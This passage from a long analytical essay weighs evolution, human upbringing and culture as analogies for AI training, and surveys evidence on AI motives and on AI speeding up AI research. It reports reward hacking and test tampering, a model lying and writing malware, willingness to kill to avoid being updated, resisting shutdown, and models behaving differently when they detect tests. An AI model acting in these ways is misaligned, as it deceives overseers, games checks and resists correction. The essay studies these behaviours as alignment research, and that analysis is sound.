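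Pope adds a difference that may be the most important. Selection can act only on traits that vary, and no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so nobody could value it more than anyone else did. He quotes Hubinger and colleagues, who themselves argued that early humans couldn't infer the existence of DNA from anything they saw or heard, so a brain that pursued fitness would have needed an inborn model of genetics. By contrast, an AI that learns from human writing will have some concept of what people want, and training can act on it.

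Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the genome is a bottleneck but argue that this difference makes AI less likely to become kind. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A small genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, so genes that made people genuine friends were a simple way to produce that appearance. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it relies less on such a shortcut. A model can also learn to predict what kind people say without becoming kind, just as it can imitate drunken speech without being drunk.

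This might be true, but Yudkowsky and Soares offer it only as a suspicion. They first used human evolution to infer that AI would fail as humans had failed, but now they argue that AI will lack something that made humans succeed. Both points could be right, but the second is a claim about neural networks that human history can't confirm. The remaining part of the original argument, that many motives can produce the same behaviour in training, is worth taking seriously and doesn't depend on evolution.

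The precision of gradient descent, which Barnett and colleagues point to, doesn't fully answer that argument, because precision helps only when developers know which distinctions to train. Gradient descent can adjust every parameter in the maze agent and still leave it heading for red things, since the training rewards never distinguished red things from doors.

Developers can, however, add blue doors to the training mazes. The philosopher Will MacAskill emphasises this advantage over evolution. Developers can observe an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can also examine its internal workings and train away a general desire for power, which evolution often rewarded. Defenders of the analogy answer that developers can't safely test the situation that matters most, in which an AI really could escape human control. A capable AI may notice if the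 opportunity is fake, and giving it a real one is dangerous.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, raises a further objection about drives. He argues that living things have goals of their own because they must constantly maintain themselves or die. Language models produce text for people and take their goals from users' instructions, so he expects them to have no urge to survive or dominate. They also absorb human values from the text they learn from.

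This is a good reason not to expect AI to have an animal's instincts, but a goal that comes from an instruction can still lead to harmful actions. In AISI's tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 acted against real people while pursuing a task the testers had given it.

### Genes and brains as a partly solved problem

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller also compares evolution with AI training, but he focuses on where evolution succeeded. Genes are extremely simple and slow compared with the brains they build, much as people might be compared with a superintelligent AI. Yet most animals spend their lives doing things that help their genes survive. Miller therefore sees the relation between genes and brains as an alignment problem that evolution has solved fairly well, at least in surviving species.

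To explain how, he uses a computer simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Simulated creatures lived in a world with food, obstacles and predators. Each creature had one network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation as good or bad. The creature's genes fixed the rating network for life, while the action network learned from the ratings. Creatures received no outside signal of success. Those with bad rating networks could learn to run towards predators, and they got better at it with practice until they were eaten. Over many generations, selection left creatures whose ratings were good enough for learning to be useful.

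Miller cautions that evolution produced workable reward systems only through an immense number of failures, while developers of very powerful AI may not be able to tolerate even one. The evolved systems are also complicated. Animals have separate motives for feeding, mating, avoiding predators and much else, and these often conflict, as when a gazelle wants to graze near lions. Miller doubts that developers could achieve the same thing with a single clever reward function.

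His comparison is useful because it identifies conditions for success. Genes influence brains again in every generation, and failures usually die without destroying everything else. Misaligned AI could differ in both respects. But his evidence comes from survivors, so it shows what a working solution looks like better than it shows how likely developers are to find one.

### Upbringing, addiction and moral education

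Pope would use learning within a person's lifetime, rather than evolution, as the main evidence about what AI will want. Learning changes the connections that produce behaviour in both a child's brain and a neural network, while evolution changes the genes that build the brain. Researchers can also observe people learning today and run experiments, whereas they know little about which pressures shaped the ancestral mind. They have billions of people to study, but only one case of human evolution.

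When Pope wrote *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he gave human learning roughly 60% of the weight as evidence about AGI, evolution 4%, and other sources, such as economics and existing AI, 36%. He later moved much of the weight to existing AI.

The billions of cases of human learning are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all human brains share a design and a set of evolved rewards. They are not independent samples of possible learning systems. Physicists have a similar problem with dumb holes, which are fluid analogues of black holes, because successful experiments in many fluids can't rule out that black holes behave differently. Pope concedes that human learning covers only a tiny part of the range of possible minds, but argues that human evolution covers even less.

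Upbringing suggests that values follow experience fairly closely. Pope argues that someone who grew up with dogs and loves them probably wouldn't want a future without dogs, and he doubts that great power would change that. Barnett and colleagues argue from moral education that you can predict that a child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will come to think so too.

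S.K. answers with the example of extramarital sex, which many societies have condemned without preventing it. The two examples concern different things, belief and conduct. Moral education may reliably convince people that something is wrong but be much less reliable at changing what they do when tempted. Medieval Christian bankers knew that the Church forbade usury, but some of them hid interest in the exchange rates of foreign bills. AI developers worry about this gap between stated values and conduct.

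People also behave well partly because others can punish them. A commenter on *My Objections* argued that most people refrain from stealing because society enforces the rule, and that they often mistreat outsiders such as farmed animals or weaker countries. If powerful AIs learned this morality and treated people as the weaker outsiders, the result would be terrible. The argument overlooks people who are kind to outsiders when nobody requires it, but it shows that an AI could have very human values and still be dangerous.

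Addiction is evidence about whether a learner comes to want reward itself. Pope imagines a button that would give someone the greatest possible reward but kill a beloved relative. Most people wouldn't press it, because they care more about their family than about activating their reward circuits. Many people likewise avoid heroin because they expect it to be rewarding and fear what it would make them want. By this standard, Pope says, people are misaligned with their reward system. So within-lifetime learning also supports the weak conclusion, with far more cases than evolution provides. But it suggests the resulting values are less mysterious, because they resemble what a person found rewarding in the past.

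Addiction shows that a person's values can give way once they have experienced a strong enough reward. This suggests that occasionally rewarding an AI model for cheating during training could matter a great deal, even if the model would otherwise have had no tendency to cheat. The comparison is limited, because tolerance and withdrawal depend on the body, and a model whose parameters stay fixed after training can't become addicted while people use it.

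Comparing AI training to a child's upbringing can mislead in the same way, because children are born with motives that an AI may lack. Miller criticises theories in which a few simple rewards produce all human values, since evolution supplied children with many specific motives. Parents can teach a child to share partly because the child already cares about approval and fairness. An AI given the same lessons without those motives might learn only to say what its teachers like to hear.

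### What the evidence from AI shows

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares still relying on evolution as evidence about AI to estimating one war's casualties from the average of all past wars when detailed reports from that war are available. Researchers can now observe directly how trained AI systems behave. If training resembles evolution in the way Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, models should acquire motives that nobody could have predicted from what developers rewarded. If it resembles upbringing, misbehaviour should mostly come from what developers rewarded, including by mistake, and better training should make it rarer.

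#### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted, fits both analogies. In February 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made broken programs pass their tests. According to Anthropic's report on the model, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, the model most often did this by returning the expected test values directly, and sometimes by altering the tests. One user reported that the model apologised when caught, then cheated again in places harder to spot.

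The reward-hacking model pursued something close to what training measured instead of what the developers wanted, as the evolution argument predicts. But it was easy to understand why the model failed in this way. A student who earns marks only for correct answers may also learn to copy them. Reward hacking is therefore evidence for the weak conclusion that training can produce goals the developers didn't intend, but not that an AI's motives are unpredictable.

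Differences between models are more informative. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and one Google model cheated almost eight times as often as the other.

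Developers train all these models by gradient descent, so the method alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats. That supports the comparison with upbringing, in which the content of the lessons matters. But the models also differ in size and ability, and nobody varied only the training. Yudkowsky and Soares could also answer that a low rate of cheating doesn't reveal a model's motives.

#### Behaviour that depends on being tested

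Low rates are also less reassuring if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. In the small experiment by peralice, announcing a benchmark changed the rate at which Fable 5.1 took a tempting shortcut by only 4 percentage points, but lowered the newer Fable 5.2's rate by 27. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 whether or not the benchmark was announced.

This fits both analogies. Children learn to behave when a teacher is watching, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce honesty that depends on the situation. The announcement may simply have made the rules clearer, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5.2 has a hidden goal. But it means Gray Swan's rates could understate how often some models would cheat in ordinary use.

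#### Strange motives or human ones

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list several incidents from 2025 that they attribute to alien drives. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models showed a willingness to kill a person to avoid being updated. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions, although if asked, it would say that doing so was harmful.

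Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are all distinctly human, and count these behaviours as evidence of human drives in AI. They have a point about where the behaviours came from, since language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of blackmail and antisemitism. Evolution has no counterpart to this kind of learning, and a child's upbringing has only a partial one. The behaviours are therefore evidence against the models having motives with no resemblance to ours, but they don't show that the models are safe.

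Anthropic believed that the final version of Opus 4 behaved roughly like other deployed models, though it hadn't repeated the same tests. If that is right, further training removed much of the worst behaviour, as the comparison with upbringing would suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect the behaviour to improve, because they think training can make a model act pleasantly whatever its motives, so the improvement can't settle the disagreement about motives.

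Some incidents fit the analogy with evolution better. S.K. points to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it online. Claude models have shown a related fascination. It is hard to see who would have rewarded this, and it looks more like the peacock's tail than like a trained behavior taken too far. The examples so far are mostly anecdotes, but the case that training produces unpredictable motives would be much stronger if researchers found many such interests that they couldn't trace to the training.

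Emergent misalignment is also hard to classify. Betley and colleagues trained models only to write insecure code, but the models also gave malicious answers on other subjects, which is a warning that training can generalise unpredictably. Yet the effect resembles upbringing too, since a child who learns to cheat at school may become dishonest elsewhere.

Some people find this encouraging because good behaviour might spread from one area to others in the same way. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a language model can switch between personas, and that what matters is whatever chooses among them. Researchers could test this by training models to be honest in a few areas, then measuring their honesty in very different situations, including ones where lying would clearly help them.

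#### The missing plots

Barnett and colleagues think their best evidence is that millions of people use AI every day in situations that training never covered, yet rarely if ever catch a model plotting against humanity. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain away any good behaviour as a pretence, which makes the theory impossible to refute. Without specific evidence, they say, suspecting a model of pretending is as unreasonable as suspecting a colleague who brings home-made biscuits of planning to poison the office.

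S.K. replies that no known model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model with such a goal would gain nothing by acting on it now. The reply is fair, but it also means that the models' present behaviour can't support the strong conclusion. The biscuit comparison also has a weakness. People know far more about why colleagues bring biscuits than about what produces friendly behaviour in a language model, because they share their colleagues' motives and have met many colleagues.

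The evidence from AI supports the weak conclusion more directly than evolution does. The differences in cheating rates also make me doubt that training has as little control over behaviour as the strong conclusion implies. But people separated sex from reproduction only once they were capable enough to invent contraception, and no AI in these tests had gained an option that changed its situation as much.

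## Human culture and whether AI abilities will jump suddenly

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares predicted that some team's AI will one day suddenly start to work well far outside its training, and will master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and expects the AI's good behaviour to break down at the same time.

His main evidence is our own species. People went from stone tools to Moon rockets while their genes barely changed, without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. A graph of the best airspeed, altitude or cargo capacity of any animal over time bends sharply upwards once people start to build machines.

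Soares also explains why ability should spread further than good behaviour. An AI can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, and can use what it learns in one field in others. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards what the developers want. He imagines a company that concludes alignment is easy after training AI systems to let certain characters in a game switch them off. Then a much more capable system works out that it can't achieve its goals if it is off, and starts to avoid shutdown.

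The turn doesn't require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the gain to improve it further. Soares points out that people surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

### Pope's arithmetic

Pope rejects evolution as evidence about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, as he does about an AI's goals. He thinks the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die. They pass on only their genes, which selection changes slightly each generation. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, it began to accumulate.

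He estimates how much difference this made. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. The number of updates per generation is

*2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion*.

Selection makes one update in that time. Pope assumes that a brain update adds at least as much information as a selection update. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters lasting culture, culture advances 1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 = 126,000 times as fast as the genes, which he rounds to 100,000.

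AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. To copy evolution, they would have to train a network for billions of steps, delete it, adjust the design slightly and start again. Instead, they put most of their computation into one large training run. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all its predecessors together used only 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 1/9 as much as it does, so even reusing all of their computation would gain little. Pope concludes that the sudden jump in human abilities is no evidence that AI abilities will jump too.

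The arithmetic depends on treating one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, an equivalence nobody has measured. It also implies that almost any animal that learns from its parents should have had a leap of its own, which most have not, because even if a species passed on only one millionth of what it learned, the calculation would have its culture advancing about 1,300 times as fast as its genes.

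### What other animals pass on

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the history behind the calculation. Passing lessons to offspring is so useful that many ways to do it have evolved, including imitation, teaching and chemical signals. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit thinks this gives monkeys plenty of capacity to copy their parents. If so, a lack of that capacity can't explain why monkeys had no leap.

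He offers other explanations, such as language, or fire, which let people spend less energy on digestion. Culture may also have started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas compete and spread much faster than genes. In a deliberately fanciful example, he imagines that reciting one particular sequence of 128 bits gave our ancestors a magic spell. A species could have been well able to transmit knowledge for millions of years and lacked only the sequence. Once it found the sequence, its abilities would have jumped very suddenly, for a reason that Pope's account leaves out.

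A reader replied that these channels are much weaker than speech. Young beavers inherit a dam, but that doesn't teach them how to build one, and an animal that copies a movement doesn't learn why it works.

Recent experiments support Kulveit on the basic fact. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if they held open a drawer, put in a ball and pushed the drawer shut. None of them worked it out in three months. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to do it. That year, Alice Bridges and colleagues also found that bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from a trained bee, although bees without a teacher never solved it.

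These animals learned from others what they hadn't discovered alone, but people had to start the tradition, and the learners didn't improve on it. Homing pigeons do improve on the routes they learn. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro flew pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice. Over five such generations, the routes became more direct than those of birds that flew alone or kept the same partner. But no route can be shorter than a straight line, so the pigeons soon have little left to improve. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that this kind of limit is what separates animal culture from human culture. Other species accumulate culture too, but only human culture seems able to keep growing without limit.

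Kulveit is therefore right that our ancestors weren't the first animals to pass on what they learned. But a modified version of Pope's account survives. Suppose each generation discovers an amount *a* of useful knowledge and passes on a fraction *r* of all it has. The total settles at

*K = a/(1 − r)*.

If each generation passes on a fraction *r* of what it knows, and *r* is 0.5, total knowledge levels off at twice what one generation discovers. It levels off at ten times that amount if *r* is 0.9 and a hundred times if *r* is 0.99, and it grows without limit if *r* is 1. Better transmission can therefore have little effect while *r* is low and an enormous effect as *r* approaches 1. This would explain why chimpanzees can copy each other but have not developed advanced technology. The model is only an illustration, and nobody knows the value of *r* for early humans.

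Culture may not fully explain the jump in human abilities. A commenter on Pope's essay pointed out that humans seem to have made two leaps. The second came when farming societies became vastly more capable than earlier groups, which already had culture. If culture removed the bottleneck the first time, something else must explain the second leap, and that cause might apply to AI.

### When a known cause cancels the evidence

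Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI, we have no reason to mention evolution when we forecast AI progress, even as an illustration.

He explains the rule with a story about cars. Engineers are trying to build a reliable car, and someone warns them that powerful cars tend to explode, citing the cars made by a company called EVO-Inc. The engineers investigate and find that EVO-Inc. is run by insane space clowns who use land mines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can avoid this by not fitting land mines, so they needn't worry about cars exploding in general.

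The rule is right in the story. Once the engineers know that the mines caused the explosions and that their own cars have no mines, they can learn nothing more about their cars from the explosions. Statisticians say that a known cause "screens off" its effect. In the formula for analogies, the credence *x* in a shared mechanism is zero.

The rule fails when people only believe they know the cause, which is Kulveit's main objection. If someone gives Pope's explanation a credence of 0.7 and divides the other 0.3 equally between causes that AI shares and causes that it doesn't, then *x* is 0.15. If they gave a leap in AI a credence of 0.1 on other grounds, they should now raise it to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235. Even a fairly confident supporter of Pope's explanation should therefore treat the human case as some evidence for a leap in AI.

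Whether a cause is present in AI can also depend on how broadly we describe it. AI training doesn't kill off a generation of animals, but it may still throw away learning. Kulveit gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new conversation and finding that the model hasn't retained it. A model that talks to millions of people could learn a great deal if it kept the lessons of each conversation. Developers can save conversations and train later models on them, but it isn't clear how much this would improve the models' abilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI acts on its own and how much people supervise it.

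Even when the cause is absent, the event may be evidence about something else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, noted that if a company with land mines for hubcaps had come to dominate the car market, we would learn something important about whether to trust carmakers. Similarly, if Pope is right, evolution left an enormous gain unused for hundreds of millions of years. This is a weak reason to suspect that AI researchers have also missed large gains, because researchers look for them deliberately and evolution didn't.

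Mowshowitz also objects that Pope's standard would discard most historical evidence about AI, because the exact mechanism behind a past event almost never applies to AI. He overstates this, since the standard covers only events whose causes we understand, and there are few of those. But Mowshowitz is right that Pope demands too close a match. Pope says developers could repeat the human leap only if they deliberately created a learning process inside another one, gave it billions of times more power than the outer process and let it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz replies that the inner process needn't be created deliberately, or be billions of times more powerful, to escape control.

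### Two other routes to rapid progress

Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress, and he describes two ways it could happen. AI could do AI research, or it could seek out new training data that teaches it useful skills. In the first case, he expects progress to speed up sharply around the time when AI contributes more to the research than people do. But he expects a smaller leap than culture gave people, because neither route would suddenly start a process many thousands of times faster than the one before.

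He also expects alignment methods to keep working. He lists eight of them alongside eleven recent advances in AI, such as better ways to spread training across many chips, and doubts that any advance would ruin any of the methods. He suggests testing this by picking a method and an advance at random. Mowshowitz answers that such tests involve models of roughly the same ability, while Soares's prediction is about far more capable ones.

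Mowshowitz sees less difference than Pope does between culture and AI that does AI research. In both cases, one generation improves the training of the next. Farming societies lasted for millennia before industry, and industrial societies lasted for centuries before computers. He thinks the next step could take a few years at most, which he would consider a sharp enough turn.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

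By late 2026 researchers could test for the bend that Pope described. The testing organisation METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

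Both figures are uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when other companies' models were included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Claude Mythos and no other change. The steadier acceleration appears when Anthropic's unreleased models are added. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

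If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have helped researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. AI is speeding up only the software part of effective compute. At Epoch's rates for 2020 to 2025 (3-fold a year for software and 3.6-fold for physical compute, or 10.8-fold together), doubling the overall pace on a logarithmic scale while physical compute grows as before requires software to improve

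*(2 log 10.8 − log 3.6) / log 3 ≈ 3.2*

times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, and she uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about AI's share.

Researchers also need computation for their experiments. Cotra assumes that this matters as much as their labour, so that

*rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)*.

If only labour increases, it has to grow by the square of the speed-up, which is 4-fold to 9-fold. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she guesses that the figure is now about 10, which would mean that Anthropic's researchers get ten days' work done each day. The researchers' own informal estimates average about 12, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

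An earlier estimate by Kwa (2026) relied instead on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that, if the code was of the same quality, coding agents alone must have made each researcher more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

#### A rival explanation

The blogger Nostalgebraist suspects that much of the acceleration has nothing to do with AI helping researchers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, Nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before they answer. AI agents were not good enough then to have caused that change. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration in late 2025. If each company's progress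 accelerated only once, Anthropic may simply have adopted the same kind of training later.

Epoch AI also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure uses unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch suggests that developers hadn't focused training on tasks like these. This result counts against a sudden improvement in general ability, at least in that period.

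METR may have had good grounds for rejecting Nostalgebraist's explanation, but its reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted. Future data could help distinguish the two explanations. A new training method should raise the rate of progress once, while AI that speeds up its own development should keep raising it. Continued acceleration isn't guaranteed, because new ideas get harder to find, but METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent it.

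### The bend in pretraining loss

The trend in OpenAI's data bends more sharply. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on some of its own code. It measured loss as log-perplexity, the logarithm of roughly how many equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the number of options shrank by about 2% a year at first and by about 14% a year later.

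The steep part of the curve may reflect a company catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this account, human researchers solved the problem, then applied their accumulated ideas and spare computation all at once. The curve should flatten when that backlog runs out.

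The flat part supports this reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became much more capable. Part of the bend could also come from OpenAI testing the models on only a small amount of text.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of overall capability show no bend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how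 well they use longer outputs.

### How the predictions compare with the data

The data from both companies show progress getting faster, but the speedup is far smaller than the one from human culture. Pope estimates that culture was about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a factor of 2, and the factor of 7.1 for OpenAI covers only one stage of training. If METR is right about the cause, the speedup resembles the bend that Pope predicted from AI doing AI research. It is too early to say how large the effect will become, because a self-reinforcing process can start slowly.

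The evidence for Pope's other route, better training data, is less direct. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained small models with public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. This fits Pope's view that learners improve mainly because they get better material to learn from. But it doesn't show that AI can find that material for itself, and the results may differ for much larger models.

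There is also little sign of the sudden breadth that Soares described. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared popular extrapolations with data on AI performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models can therefore improve very quickly on well-defined tasks while remaining much less reliable at the messier work that people do.

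Soares said he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he didn't say which. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and researchers have not reported the general collapse of good behaviour that he expects. He could answer that skill in mathematics isn't yet the ability to reshape the world.

He also predicted that models would score better on tests of alignment before the turn, and that this would give developers a false sense of security. A finding in METR's *Notes* makes this harder to dismiss. In November 2026, researchers had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake.

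## Breeding, wild evolution and whether AI will become selfish

Arguments from human evolution treat natural selection as something that resembles AI training. Some researchers argue more directly that natural selection acts on AI systems themselves, or soon will. They don't have to show that gradient descent works like selection, but they do have to show that selection will make AI selfish, as it made many animals, and the dispute is mostly about this.

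### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated conditions that together are enough for natural selection:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from each other.
- Heredity: new members resemble the ones they come from.
- Differences in reproduction: some variants leave more descendants than others.

These conditions don't require genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI can meet all three. Companies offer many models, and customers adapt them with their own data and instructions. A copied model is identical to the original, and developers build new versions out of old ones. Even a model trained from scratch inherits the designs, data and training tasks that worked for its predecessors. Popular models run on more machines and rivals imitate them, while companies retire the less successful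 ones.

Web browsers also meet Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks uses them as an example. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Nobody worries that browsers will become selfish, so meeting the conditions can't be enough to make a technology dangerous. The conditions imply that a population will change, but not what it will change into.

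The Price equation, which Hendrycks also relies on, makes this clearer. If *z* is the amount of some trait an individual has and *w* is the number of its descendants, then

*change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average number of descendants and *Δz* is how much descendants differ from their parent. The first term measures selection, and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second measures what happens to the trait on the way from parent to descendant.

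Suppose half of all running copies of AI models flatter their users. Each flattering copy leaves 1.2 descendants on average, and each of the others leaves 0.8. The first term, the effect of selection, is then 0.1, so the share of flatterers rises from 50% to 60%. But suppose developers also retrain the models between generations, and this stops a quarter of the flatterers' descendants from flattering. The second term, the effect of changes between parent and descendant, is then −0.15, so the share falls to 45% even though flatterers still leave more descendants. The second term is usually small in wild animals, but it can be large in AI because developers can directly change a model's behaviour before they release its successor.

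### Hendrycks on competition

Hendrycks calls an organism or an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A lion with a gene for kindness to all cubs would have fewer cubs of his own, so the gene would not last.

He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to have a similar effect on AI. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, plus anything illegal that is hard to detect. It will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Agents may also spread because they seem useful when they aren't, or because they have made themselves hard to switch off. Once AI systems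 develop their own successors, a generation could last minutes. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful ones would take its customers.

The argument depends on a very broad definition of selfishness. Hendrycks says that when an AI automates a task and leaves somebody without a job, this is often selfish behaviour without any intent, a standard that would also apply to ordinary machines such as tractors. His conclusion that AI will deceive people and take power also requires competition to reward deception in particular. His example of the two companies shows how this could happen if customers care more about results than about how an agent gets them, and if the fines are lower than the profits.

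### AI as a domestic animal

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents, copying is accurate but not perfect, and the population changes in many small steps.

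AI differs from the clear cases in several ways. Developers constantly borrow ideas from each other, so a model has no definite parents. New designs can differ from old ones in large leaps. Computers also copy files with very few errors, so it is unclear where small random variations would come from. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent people choose which variants to keep. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild.

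Domestication is evolution in which people decide which individuals reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Boudry and Friederich think that AI is also being domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

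They claim that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, so domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop lethal AI while keeping full control over which versions it copies.

It is less clear which traits breeding will favour when a market does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation, where airlines compete hard but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the costs helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer under competition.

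Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well, but they don't think either difference would favour selfishness. They point out that breeders knew nothing about the molecules of inheritance for most of history.

These examples show that competition does not always erode safety. But plane crashes are public, and passengers have an obvious reason to avoid an airline that has had one. A customer may never find out that an AI agent broke a rule to finish a job, and may like the result. Customers can select only against faults they notice and care about, so Hendrycks's concern is strongest where the harm is hidden or falls on somebody else.

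Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how people select models and pretends to be docile. They object that an AI would already need to be selfish to have a motive for pretending, so the argument may be circular. For the process to count as Darwinian, models would have to become slightly more selfish in each generation without developers noticing and responding, and they know of no good reason to expect this. They leave aside AI that becomes deceptive in some other way, though it would be just as dangerous to people.

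### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Evolvable AI means systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, given in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment, and any trait that helps them do this spreads.

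This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Both sides agree that a feral population would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is and whether breeding would stay under control.

#### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

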